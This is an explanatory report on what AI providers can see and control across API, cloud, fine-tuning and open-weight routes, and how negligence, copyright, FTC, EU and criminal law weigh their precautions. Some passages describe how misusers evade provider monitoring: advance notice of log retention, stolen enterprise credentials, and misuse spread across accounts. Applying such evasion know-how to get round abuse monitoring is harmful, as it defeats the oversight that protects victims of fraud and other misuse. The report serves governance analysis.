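# How an AI model provider could show that it took reasonable steps to restrain downstream deployers

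## Providers, deployers and what each can control

A few companies develop the most capable AI models, and a very large number of businesses build on them. A provider, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, is a company that develops an AI model and offers it to others. A deployer is a business or person that builds a product or service on a provider's model, and an end user is the person who uses that product or service. The EU's AI Act uses "deployer" more narrowly. A deployer that trains the model further on its own data is also a fine-tuner. A reseller sells access to the model itself, with or without the provider's permission.

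A provider has too many deployers to know them all well. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reports that Microsoft's service for building on OpenAI's models grew from more than 1,000 organizations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 late that year. Most deployers do ordinary work. Some commit fraud or write malicious software, and others build products with so few safeguards that strangers use them to do the same. A prosecutor, regulator or court may then want to know whether the provider took reasonable steps to prevent the misuse. The answer depends first on how the deployer got the model, because that determines what the provider can control.

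### Four routes to the end user

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a range of ways to share a model, from fully closed to fully open. Four routes cover most of what a small company could do if it wanted to sell a letter-writing assistant to other businesses.

The deployer can rent the model through the provider's API, an interface that lets the deployer's software send requests to a model on the provider's computers. Every letter then passes through those computers. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the host can monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. Most such powers are already available as products. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) surveyed the documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, and found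 a commercial basis in production for fifteen of the twenty control mechanisms he defined.

Even so, the account identifies only the letter-writing company, and the provider knows about the people behind the requests only what the company passes on. Having an account is also not the same as passing a know-your-customer check, in which the provider verifies who a customer is and what it intends to do, before or while serving it. Ansari records that OpenAI's paid usage tiers opened at payments of $5 to $1,000, which tests a customer's spending rather than its purpose. An access tier in the stricter sense is a level of model capability or permission open only to customers who meet set conditions. Anthropic has one for Claude Mythos 5, which it offers only to approved partners.

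A provider may also be unable to see the content of requests, which it needs for usage monitoring, the automated or human review of requests and outputs to find forbidden use. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. If OpenAI approves a customer for "zero data retention", it keeps that customer's content out of the logs. In exchange, the customer becomes responsible for its own users' compliance with OpenAI's usage policy, the contract document that lists the uses a provider forbids or allows on conditions. OpenAI still retains images that its classifier flags as potential child sexual abuse material. It also reserves the right to resume retaining a particular customer's flagged content where it needs to investigate severe risks, but it promises written notice in advance, which would presumably help a deployer intent on misuse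 avoid detection.

The letter-writing company might instead get the model through a cloud company's platform. What the provider can see then depends on the platform's engineering and contracts, and the contracts differ. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS copies each provider's software into accounts that the provider cannot enter, so the provider cannot see the logs or customers' prompts. Microsoft likewise does not share prompts or outputs with OpenAI when it sells OpenAI's models directly on its Foundry platform, and it monitors for abuse itself. Claude models on the same platform apparently run on Anthropic's infrastructure, though the source is a customer's post on Microsoft Learn that cites Microsoft's documentation. Google Cloud requires customers of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to share their prompts and responses with Anthropic for abuse monitoring, because Anthropic insists on it.

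These arrangements can also change within months. In June 2026, InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* reported that Bedrock customers could use the model only if they let Anthropic hold their prompts and outputs for 30 days, with human review. AWS's *Data retention* now describes that setting as a legacy one. AWS now keeps the content in its own systems for up to 30 days, where its own staff may review it, and Anthropic does not receive it. Anthropic still requires customers to accept review, and Bedrock rejects requests from those who have not, but AWS is the party that can see a violation and suspend the account. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS retains only classifier-flagged traffic for most OpenAI models, so coverage can differ considerably between two providers on the same platform.

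Suppose next that the letters sound wrong for the trade, so the company uses a fine-tuning service. It uploads examples of good letters, the host adjusts the model to match them, and the company gets a private version that still runs on the host's computers. The host can then inspect two more things, the training data and the finished model. Microsoft's documentation from March 2025 describes an automatic check that fails the job if the training data contain harmful content above a set severity. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes a test of the finished model in 13 safety categories, each with a pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks the model from deployment if too many examples in any category fail. These tests are useful for more than catching bad actors, because Williams and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data accidentally weakened a model's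 safety training.

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service to self-serve customers. It stopped accepting organizations new to fine-tuning in May 2026 and will accept no new jobs from the remaining ones after January 6, 2027. Tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the model they are based on. OpenAI will retire GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027, and every customer's tuned version will stop running at the same time.

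Finally, some providers release a model's weights, its numerical parameters, so that a company can download the model and run and change it on its own computers. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, the provider then has none of a host's powers over the downloaded copy. Without the developer's knowledge, anyone can retrain the copy, remove its safety mechanisms, build it into an autonomous agent and pass it on. Because nobody can revoke a release, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) gives special weight to the earlier decisions about which release channel to use and what documentation to publish with the weights. After release, the provider can try to trace modified versions by watermarking the weights or inferring which model a variant came from. Customer checks and usage monitoring fall to the sites that distribute models and the deployers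 that run them.

A provider can attach a license to a model's weights, but the license's legal basis is uncertain. Open-source licenses rest on copyright, and *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) doubts that copyright, which requires human authorship, covers weights. No precedent has settled the question. The same paper notes that the model cards for Qwen, a family of Chinese models, do not mention Qwen's usage policy.

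| Route | See | Refuse | Change | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own API | The account, its volume and, by default, its recent prompts and outputs | Customers, requests and outputs | The model and its safeguards | One account's access, or the whole model |
| Cloud platform | Whatever the contract allows, from nothing to full prompts and outputs | Access without agreed conditions, such as review by the cloud company | Conditions and later versions, through the cloud company | Future supply, as the contract allows; the cloud company suspends accounts |
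| Fine-tuning service (run by the provider) | The training data and test results, then traffic as on the API | A training job, or a tuned model that fails its tests | The tests and the surrounding safeguards | The tuned model, along with its base model |
| Downloadable weights | Public variants; nothing on private computers | Downloads, if the provider controls the release channel | Later releases only | No copy that someone already has |

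### Three kinds of misuse

The letter-writing company may itself be the culprit. It might open an account under a plausible name and have the model write thousands of false invoices. The provider can usefully act when it deals with the company directly, which it does when it accepts the customer and when it reviews the account's traffic. Ansari rates technical controls as holding up against a cooperative deployer and an end user of low to medium capability, but rates none as adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state.

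An honest deployer can still enable misuse by being careless. If it lets anyone sign up and passes every request straight to the model, an end user can easily use it to write phishing emails. The provider sees a single account that mixes a little fraud with a lot of legitimate business, so cutting off the account would also hurt the legitimate users. The deployer is much better placed to act because it can identify and ban the offender. Contracts reflect this division, as when AWS makes Bedrock customers responsible for what their end users put in. Such a clause assigns responsibility for the harm but doesn't by itself stop the phishing, so better evidence of reasonable steps is which safeguards the provider required deployers to build and whether it checked that they had built them.

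The third possibility is that the user is nobody's approved customer. A thief may have copied the company's API key, the secret code that identifies its account, or a reseller may be letting strangers use it. Vetting the company more thoroughly would not have stopped the thief. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reported that some recent attempts at misuse had involved stolen enterprise credentials, which are hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behavior. Anthropic added that the most sophisticated misuse can spread across many sessions and accounts. A system that scans each exchange separately and then discards it will miss the pattern.

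A precaution can work in one of these cases and fail in another. Under the new Anthropic safeguards, eligible customers can keep the monitored data in their own cloud storage. Automated systems look for signs of serious misuse and alert the customer's staff, without requiring review by Anthropic employees. This is sensible for a bank whose key has been stolen, since the bank wants to know and will act. If the customer is the wrongdoer, alerting it does very little good, and the provider must rely on having chosen its customers well. OpenAI has approached the same privacy problem differently. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI's system would send OpenAI a narrow safety signal about related interactions without retaining the customer's data.

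### What makes a step reasonable

Reasonable steps are precautions proportionate to the harm a provider could foresee, the control it had, and the burden of taking them. All three vary by model and by customer, so no fixed list of measures fits every case.

Foreseeable harm includes more than the harm a provider predicted. A company meets the legal standard of "reason to know" if a reasonable person would have recognized the violation from the available facts, even if the company did not know of it. For example, a provider has reason to know if a hundred complaints about one account are sitting in an unread mailbox. Evidence of harm from the misuse of altered models can be limited, however. Williams and colleagues (2025) found verifiable examples of concrete harm "surprisingly scarce", and suggested this might be because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm.

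The burden of a precaution includes money, lost customer privacy and the legitimate uses it would prevent. Thirty-day data retention shows how that burden can change. Anthropic introduced it with Fable 5 to detect misuse across accounts, but many customers in regulated industries could hardly use a model on those terms. Anthropic then worked with more than 100 customers on storage under the customers' control. If designs like this work as intended, privacy becomes a weaker excuse for not monitoring at all.

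Responsibility is hard to judge by control alone, because a provider partly chooses how much control it has. A company that released its weights can truthfully say that it had no means of stopping a particular fraud. If that were a complete defence, the surest way to avoid responsibility would be to give up control as early as possible. But a rule that treated every open release as negligent would lose the benefits of such releases, which include private deployment, independent auditing and less dependence on a few firms. A better approach is to judge each decision by the control the provider had when it made it. For downloadable weights, that means looking mainly at the decision to release them and the testing that came before.

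Proof of reasonable steps can matter in a legal case in three ways. First, the law may require the steps, so a provider breaks it by not taking them. Negligence claims work this way, and the accuser normally has to prove the failure. Second, the steps may be a defense. A company that would otherwise be liable must then prove that it had a proper system of prevention, so gaps in its records hurt its case. Third, the company may be liable whatever it did, and its precautions can only reduce the penalty. In all three cases, the usual evidence is a compliance program, a company's organized system for preventing, detecting and correcting violations, though the legal tests for one differ between countries and offenses.

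Whatever the legal setting, a provider may be trying to prove that a measure existed, that it applied the measure to the customer in question, or that the measure worked, and each claim needs different evidence. OpenAI's published account of its 13-category test is good evidence that the test exists. Proving that OpenAI applied it to one customer's tuned model requires the record of that job, and OpenAI logs an event with the result for each category. To show that the test works, someone would have to submit models with harmful training and models with harmless training, then count how many of each the test blocks. A year without reported misuse would not be enough, because misuse may have gone unnoticed.

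Public documents mostly prove that a control exists. In Ansari's survey, a rating of "currently deployable" means that a control's technical basis is in production use, and the survey leaves completeness and resistance to attack for separate assessment. A control that exists may also not cover every customer. Google Cloud logs suspicious prompts to its ordinary generative AI services for abuse monitoring, but by default exempts customers that have a master agreement. Proof that a provider applied a control is in private records, which can be sparse or short-lived. When Microsoft tests the safety of fine-tuned models on its platform, it logs only whether each model is deployable. Prompts that would show what a customer was doing are often deleted after 30 days, and AWS does not currently share Bedrock prompts with the model provider.

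## When the law asks whether a provider took reasonable steps

Neither the United States nor Europe has a single rule for when a provider is liable for a deployer's misuse. In the United States, the default is tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out that no law exempts software from tort claims. Section 230 shields websites from liability for what their users post, but it does not cover software in general.

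### Negligence

According to *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. The victim must prove that the provider had a duty to take care, failed to do so, and caused an injury as a result. If a customer committed a crime, the provider will also argue that only the customer should be held responsible for it.

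American courts ordinarily start from the rule that anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm owes a duty of reasonable care. Ramakrishnan reads this duty as covering a company that enables a criminal to do the harm, but courts make exceptions where they think liability would burden the public too much. They have ruled, for example, that a car dealer need not find out whether a buyer has a valid driver's license. A provider would like courts to treat it like the car dealer, while its opponents will prefer *United States v. Stevens*, a 2008 Florida case holding that whoever keeps anthrax must guard against a third party stealing it and killing someone with it. Most models are closer to the car, but a model that can design new pathogens is closer to the anthrax, so a company could easily owe a duty for one product and not for another.

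A provider may have no duty at all where fraud is concerned, because negligence law protects people against lost money or emotional distress only in narrow circumstances. Suppose again that the letter-writing company uses a model to produce thousands of false invoices. The businesses that paid them have lost only money, so a negligence claim against the provider would probably fail for lack of a duty, whatever steps the provider took. Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend the duty to cases in which a carelessly released model itself defrauds someone. That would help much less when a person commits the fraud and the model only follows instructions.

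Courts in many states also consider whether the harm was foreseeable when they decide whether a duty exists. A general model has so many uses that a provider can plausibly say it did not foresee any particular one. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* describes a similar view from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that reports on how English law applies to new technology. The taskforce thinks it may be difficult to show that a given use of a foundation model was foreseeable, and that negligence liability is more likely to fall on the businesses that build and deploy applications.

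Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, argues the other way for personal injuries caused by autonomous AI agents. He wants courts to ask only whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, and to accept physical injury through misuse as one such kind. He reasons that developers chose performance over predictability and should not benefit from the resulting surprises. This is more convincing for malfunctions than for misuse, because developers did not create the person who misuses the agent. But providers' own usage policies list the misuses they expect, so a provider that has forbidden phishing in writing will struggle to persuade a court that it could not have foreseen it.

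A provider's duties might also grow with what it learns about a user. Under American law that began with the California case *Tarasoff*, a therapist may have to protect people whom a patient threatens. Lawfare reports that 29 states impose a duty to warn or protect and another 17 permit therapists to disclose threats. It discusses whether AI companies should owe a similar duty once they determine that a user is seriously dangerous. If courts imposed such a duty, a provider that monitored its users and then ignored what it found would be in a worse legal position than it is now.

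If the provider owed a duty, its precautions matter most directly at the next stage, breach, when the court or jury asks what a reasonable provider would have done. It may consider the model's benefits as well as its harms. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that makes sending email so efficient that a criminal can spread malware to many more computers. He thinks it implausible that the provider should be liable simply for releasing the model. He is much less forgiving of a provider whose model gives a suicidal user dangerous information when readily available monitoring would have caught strong signs of distress. Several developers now have such monitoring, so a competitor without it would need to explain why.

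Two more of his examples concern the choice of customers. In the first, a provider licenses its model's weights to a university, which carelessly fine-tunes them into a diagnostic tool, and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis. Ramakrishnan doubts that any court would hold the provider liable unless the provider had reason to suspect the university of carelessness. In the second, the provider thinks a model too dangerous to release but gives a copy to an outside tester without adequate checks, and a malicious employee there steals it. A proper check would have revealed that the tester's operations were compromised, so the provider could be negligent. The examples suggest that a provider may trust ordinary customers until it has reason to doubt them, but must check the recipient before handing over a really dangerous model.

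If liability depends on precautions, a provider also has a reason to take them when the possible damage exceeds what it could pay. Ramakrishnan imagines a company worth less than $1 trillion choosing between two ways to release a model. One carries a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in damage, and the other, more profitable option carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. If the company must pay regardless of its precautions, a disaster bankrupts it either way, so it has no financial reason to give up the extra profit. If it must pay only when it has been careless, choosing the safer release might save it from bankruptcy.

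Causation is often the hardest part for the victim, who must connect the harm to what the provider did wrong, for example by showing that a missing safety test would have caught the problem. Showing that a criminal used the model isn't enough, because the criminal might have managed without it. Courts have loosened these requirements when strict proof would defeat a whole class of deserving claims. If a company failed to give a warning, some courts presume that the victim would have heeded one. In *Zuchowicz v. United States*, a federal appeals court held that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and such an accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers*, a ship's captain did not turn back for a missing crewman, whom his shipmates had last seen more than five hours before they noticed he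 was gone. Nobody could say that a search would have found him, yet the owners had to pay full damages.

A victim with strong evidence of carelessness can therefore expect some leniency on causation. Records showing that a provider took real care both rebut the allegation of breach and give the judge less reason to be lenient on the rest of the claim.

The criminal's own choice does not automatically free the provider from liability. Section 449 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of court-made law, says that if the likelihood of a crime is what made the conduct careless, the crime does not prevent liability. Otherwise, a provider that should have guarded against a crime would be excused whenever that crime occurred. A provider whose model is part of a deployer's product has a better argument in cases about component makers. In *O'Neil v.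 Crane* (2012), California's Supreme Court refused to make the manufacturer of a sound component liable, in negligence or without fault, for harm from other companies' products used with it. The court reasoned in part that no manufacturer could insure against every hazard in every such product.

### The case against liability for misuse

Opponents of liability first argue that a provider cannot charge for all the benefits of its model. A model that gives good medical information helps many people who pay little or nothing for it. If the provider must pay for every harm but collects only some of the benefits, it will make the model refuse too often. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a question about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine, which most people ask for good reasons and a few ask to hurt themselves. He also thinks liability has probably driven some useful products, including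 vaccines, off the market. A general model has so many possible misuses that its maker cannot foresee them all or easily insure against them all.

An English court answered this in 1880 in a case about a dangerous machine, saying that a business that cannot pay for the damage it does ought to stop. More recently, the law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that governments subsidize the benefits separately and leave companies to pay for the harms. Ramakrishnan replies that even a heavily subsidized company would gain by refusing any individual request that might lead to a lawsuit. A subsidy could fix that only if somebody designed it separately for each capability, which no legislature is likely to do.

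These objections seem right about strict liability (liability without fault). They are weaker against negligence, because negligence law is not supposed to make a careful provider pay damages. Ramakrishnan admits that it could still deter providers from useful work, since lawsuits are expensive and juries make mistakes, and he suggests that judges may need to dismiss weak claims early. Liability may also discourage providers from investigating their own risks. Ramakrishnan does not settle how far liability for misuse should go, but he calls the view that there should be none indefensible.

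American product liability is a less certain route. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida treated a chatbot as a product, but no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service. If it is a product, the provider could in some cases be liable without proof of carelessness. But courts usually judge a design by weighing its risks against its usefulness, which comes close to asking whether the provider was careful. Product liability also applies only to products that somebody sells or commercially distributes, so it would not cover a stolen model, and almost certainly would not cover a model whose weights the provider gave away for no commercial advantage.

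### Cox and the customer's wrong

Secondary liability, unlike negligence, holds a provider responsible for someone else's violation rather than its own carelessness. The leading recent decision on it is the Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Cox sells internet access to about six million subscribers, some of whom used it to copy music illegally. Over roughly two years, a monitoring firm working for the record companies sent Cox 163,148 notices, each naming an internet address where it had detected infringement.

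Cox did have a preventive program. Its contract forbade infringement, and the company warned a subscriber after the second notice, suspended service if more arrived, and considered ending service after thirteen. But in those two years it cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Employees had also written that they did not want to lose the revenue. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement that the notices identified. A jury nevertheless awarded the record companies $1 billion. An appeals court ordered the damages reassessed but agreed that Cox was liable because it kept serving customers it knew were infringing.

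On March 25, 2026, the Supreme Court reversed. Justice Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a company is liable for contributing to a user's infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. The copyright owner can prove this only by showing that the company induced the infringement, for example by advertising its software as a tool for piracy, or that the service is "tailored" to infringement, meaning that it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. A company is not liable merely because it knew about infringement and did too little to stop it.

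Preventive steps matter very little under this rule. Thomas mentions Cox's warnings and suspensions as evidence that Cox had not encouraged anyone to infringe. But a company that had never sent a warning would also avoid liability, as long as it did not promote piracy and its service had many lawful uses. Internet companies that reasonably implement a policy of cutting off repeat infringers have a statutory defense, but few will need it because the claim against them is so unlikely to succeed.

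Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but disagreed with almost all of the majority's reasoning. She thought the majority had no good reason to limit liability to two kinds, and would have left room for the ordinary law of aiding and abetting. That also requires intent, but a court can sometimes infer intent from knowledge. If you hand someone a gun, certain that he will shoot somebody, the law may treat you as having meant to help. She objected that, under the majority's rule, an internet company could sell a connection to a man who announces that his last one was cut off for years of piracy, without risking liability. Under her approach, a provider's liability would depend heavily on what it knew about a particular customer and what it did next. She concluded, however, that nobody could prove that Cox intended to help its infringing subscribers.

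The *Cox* ruling has already changed copyright cases against AI companies. In October 2025, Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) described a decision that let music publishers pursue Anthropic for knowingly allowing its model Claude to reproduce lyrics for users. Such claims became much harder to sustain after *Cox*. News publishers suing OpenAI dropped their claim that it had materially contributed to users' infringement, and ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026) reported in August that the judge would not let them add a new contributory claim against Microsoft. The image company Midjourney has also relied on *Cox* in asking a court to end the film studios' contributory claim, according to Mealey's *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026).

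A provider can still lose. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) describes two early decisions, both of which only let a case continue. In the first, book authors alleged that NVIDIA gave customers scripts for downloading a dataset that contained pirated books. NVIDIA answered that its software as a whole had many lawful uses, but the judge considered only the scripts, which plausibly had none. A provider should therefore be careful about any special tools it ships with a general-purpose model. In the second, a photographer had sent Twitter more than 100 notices and said that Twitter did nothing. The judge distinguished Cox because it had at least tried to discourage infringement. That distinction is hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's statement that knowledge and insufficient action cannot create liability, and another court may well disagree. Technology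 & Marketing Law Blog's *eBay Defeats Contributory Copyright Claim* describes a case in which eBay apparently honored each takedown notice but did not keep the products from reappearing. The court held that knowingly leaving listings up was not inducement.

*Cox* also did not change vicarious liability, a second kind of copyright liability that applies to a company that profits directly from infringement and has the right and ability to supervise the infringer. The appeals court had cleared Cox of this because Cox charged a flat monthly fee whatever its subscribers did online, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). A provider that charges by the amount of text a model processes and generates cannot make quite the same argument, and it has more power to supervise than Cox had.

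The decision has limited reach outside copyright. Part of the Court's reasoning was that Congress usually creates secondary liability expressly and had not done so in the Copyright Act, and the Court did not consider negligence. But the justices have taken a similar approach to aiding and abetting, as Sotomayor's opinion recounts. In 2023 they held that social-media companies had not aided a terrorist group's attack by failing to remove enough of the group's content, and in 2025 that gun manufacturers had not aided illegal sales merely by knowing that some dealers made them. A provider that knows only that some of its customers must be criminals is therefore fairly safe from this kind of claim. It is less clear what a provider risks if it continues to serve a particular customer it knows to be a criminal.

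### Rytr and reason to know

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, can act against a company that gives others the means to deceive the public. In September 2024 it used this theory against Rytr, a small company that sold an AI writing service with a function for writing customer reviews. The FTC alleged that the service produced detailed reviews containing specifics the user had never supplied, and that some subscribers had generated hundreds or thousands of them. Inside Privacy notes that the final order, in December 2024, banned Rytr from selling any review-writing service for 20 years.

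A year later, on December 22, 2025, the FTC withdrew it. By then Andrew Ferguson, who had dissented from the original case, was chairman, and the White House had told the agency to reconsider orders that unduly burdened AI. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* found that the complaint had never described a violation. The order recognized at least three situations in which a company may be liable for giving others the means to deceive: it supplies deceptive marketing material itself, it sells something inherently deceptive, or it knows or has reason to know that the particular buyer will use the product to break the law. A review writer is not inherently deceptive, since an honest customer can use it for a first draft.

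That last possibility matters most to providers. Rytr's records showed enormous numbers of reviews, but the complaint did not allege that Rytr knew or should have known that anyone was using them to deceive, or even that anyone had published them. The FTC also rejected a separate unfairness charge because the complaint had not shown that injury was likely. Such a charge requires substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh.

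High volume alone, then, did not give Rytr reason to know. Complaints from the people deceived would have been much stronger evidence that it did. A provider has no formal defense based on having a compliance program, but if it investigates such a complaint and closes the account, it stops supplying the person it has reason to suspect. The order is an uncertain guide, however, because two commissioners adopted it in response to a White House policy, and a later commission could expect providers to infer more from their own records.

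### European duties

European law comes closer to specifying what a provider should do. The EU's AI Act has applied to providers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2025, though they have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market into compliance. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

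The provider's main duty toward deployers is to inform them. Article 53 requires a provider to give businesses that plan to build its model into their own AI systems enough documentation to understand what the model can and cannot do. The documentation must include the provider's acceptable use policy, but the article doesn't require the provider to check whether anyone obeys it. Models under a free and open-source license are exempt from the documentation duty if their weights and certain other details are public, unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

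Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk must also test the models, assess and reduce the systemic risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can enforce these duties before anybody suffers harm.

The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out measures for meeting those duties. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, while other providers must do so in another adequate way. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter names four risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model;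 cyberattacks; and large-scale harmful manipulation. These signatories must then adopt suitable safeguards, such as filtering requests and outputs, training the model to refuse, opening the API to vetted users first, and initially withholding the weights. The safeguards must also withstand attempts to defeat them, including by fine-tuning. In the copyright chapter, signatories promise to forbid infringing uses in their terms.

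The code is therefore useful evidence of what careful providers do about catastrophic misuse, but much less useful for ordinary crime. Invoice fraud, for example, is not one of the four named risks, and a provider could probably follow the whole code without doing anything about it.

The AI Act does not entitle victims to compensation, so they must seek it under national negligence laws or product liability law. In 2025 the Commission abandoned a proposed directive that would have made fault easier to prove in AI cases. The new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and the 1985 directive continues to govern earlier ones. The new directive expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product, but excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

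Under the new rules, a victim must prove that a defect caused damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, given its reasonably foreseeable use. The recitals, which explain the directive's aims, extend this to misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances. A company that makes a defective component can be liable along with the manufacturer of the finished product, so a provider could be liable for a model inside a deployer's application. A third party's contribution to the damage would not remove that liability.

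Under the directive, good precautions are not a defense in themselves, but they may help the provider show that the model was as safe as people could expect. A provider may also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states can limit this defense. If the provider defies a court order to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the provider proves otherwise. Like American negligence law, the directive is of little use against fraud, because it covers death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not money paid on a false invoice, and companies cannot claim compensation under it at all.

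### State statutes

Texas gives providers the broadest protection from other people's misuse. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 1, 2026, forbids developing or deploying an AI system with certain intentions, such as encouraging people to harm themselves or commit crimes. Only the attorney general can enforce it. A defendant is not liable if another person used its system in a forbidden way, even if the defendant did nothing to prevent it. The statute also presumes that the defendant used reasonable care unless the state proves otherwise. A separate defense, for a defendant's own violations, does reward effort. It protects a company that discovers the violation through outside feedback, adversarial testing, or, if the company follows a recognized framework for managing AI risk, internal review. These protections apply only to cases under the statute,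 so a victim suing in negligence would not face them.

Colorado took a different approach in its AI Act of 2024. It required developers of systems that make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire, to use reasonable care to guard against discrimination. A developer that followed the Act's specific requirements would be presumed to have used reasonable care, though this presumption would not have helped in a fraud case. The legislature postponed the Act's start from February to June 2026 and then took up a narrower replacement, so the presumption is better treated as a model for future laws than as protection a provider can rely on.

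A 2025 Utah law offers a narrower defense. The supplier of a mental-health chatbot can defend itself against certain charges if it wrote a detailed safety policy, filed it with the state, kept the required records and was following the policy at the time of the alleged violation.

California no longer lets a company escape civil liability by saying that the AI acted autonomously, though the company may still dispute causation and foreseeability or blame another party. The change did not create a new defense. Ramakrishnan notes that California and New York have also passed laws requiring frontier developers to disclose their precautions against the most dangerous misuse. A victim's lawyer can use such a disclosure as a standard for judging what the provider actually did.

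### Where reasonable steps are required, helpful or irrelevant

| Route | What the accuser must prove | Role of reasonable steps |
|---|---|---|
| US negligence | A duty, carelessness and causation, usually of physical injury | Required where a duty exists; irrelevant where it does not, as in many frauds |
| US contributory copyright liability | Inducement, or a service tailored to infringement | Not required; help to show that the provider did not encourage infringement |
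| FTC action over a customer's deception | Most relevantly, that the provider knew or had reason to know | No formal defense; help if the provider acts on warning signs |
| EU AI Act | Breach of a listed duty | Documentation generally required; safeguards against misuse required only for models with systemic risk |
| EU Product Liability Directive | A defect, damage and a link between them | No defense; help to show that there was no defect |
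| Texas AI statute | A forbidden intention | Irrelevant if the violation was another person's misuse |

A provider can violate sanctions law without being at fault, so having taken precautions is not a defense, although it can affect the penalty. In corporate criminal cases, a good compliance program usually matters after the offense, when prosecutors decide whether to charge the company and how severely to punish it.

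## How corporate criminal law judges a compliance program

American federal law generally makes a company criminally liable for crimes its agents commit on its behalf, and a compliance program is no defense. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels Corp.* (1972), managers had told a hotel's purchasing agent not to join a boycott of certain suppliers. He threatened one of the suppliers anyway, and an appeals court upheld the company's conviction. A program can still affect the charge and the punishment, so officials have had to specify what a good one contains. Their criteria are among the most detailed available to an AI provider, although they were written with employees in mind rather than customers.

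### The elements of an effective program

The U.S. Sentencing Commission, an agency within the judicial branch, writes the guidelines that federal judges consult at sentencing. Section 8B2.1, in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing of Organizations* (2025), defines an effective compliance and ethics program. The company must exercise due diligence to prevent and detect crime, and it must promote a culture that encourages ethical conduct and obedience to the law. At a minimum, this means seven things:

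1. The company sets standards of conduct and internal controls that are reasonably capable of reducing the likelihood of crime.
2. The board understands and oversees the program, and a senior executive has overall responsibility for it. Whoever runs it from day to day has adequate resources, appropriate authority and direct access to the board.
3. The company makes reasonable efforts to keep people out of positions of substantial authority if it knew, or should have known, that they had broken the law or otherwise acted inconsistently with the program.
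4. It trains its directors, managers and employees and, as appropriate, its agents.
5. It monitors and audits to detect crime, periodically evaluates the program, and gives employees and agents a way to report suspicions without fear of retaliation.
6. It rewards people for following the program and disciplines those who commit crimes or fail to take reasonable steps to prevent them.
7. After detecting a crime, it responds appropriately and takes reasonable steps to prevent another, changing the program if necessary.

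The company must also assess its risks periodically and adjust all seven elements accordingly. Under the commentary, for example, a business whose salespeople can set prices must have procedures to prevent and detect price-fixing. By the same reasoning, a provider whose sales staff can waive identity checks for a large account would need controls on those waivers.

A program can meet the definition even if it failed to prevent the crime for which the judge is sentencing the company. Otherwise no company could benefit, because the judge considers the program only after a conviction. But repeated similar misconduct casts doubt on whether the company took reasonable steps. Failure to follow applicable industry practice also weighs against the company. A large company must generally use more formal procedures and greater resources than a small one, which may train its staff in informal meetings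 and have its owners supervise the program.

### What the program is worth

An effective program reduces a fine through a points system. The judge starts with a base fine, which is the largest of three amounts: a figure from a table that rises with the seriousness of the offense, the company's gain, or the loss that the company caused intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The judge then calculates a culpability score, starting from 5 and adding points for factors such as managers' involvement, earlier offenses and obstruction of justice. The judge subtracts 3 points for an effective program. The judge also subtracts 1 point if the company accepts responsibility, 2 if it also cooperates fully, or 5 if it does both after promptly reporting the offense. The final score determines a minimum and a maximum multiplier, which the judge applies to the base fine.

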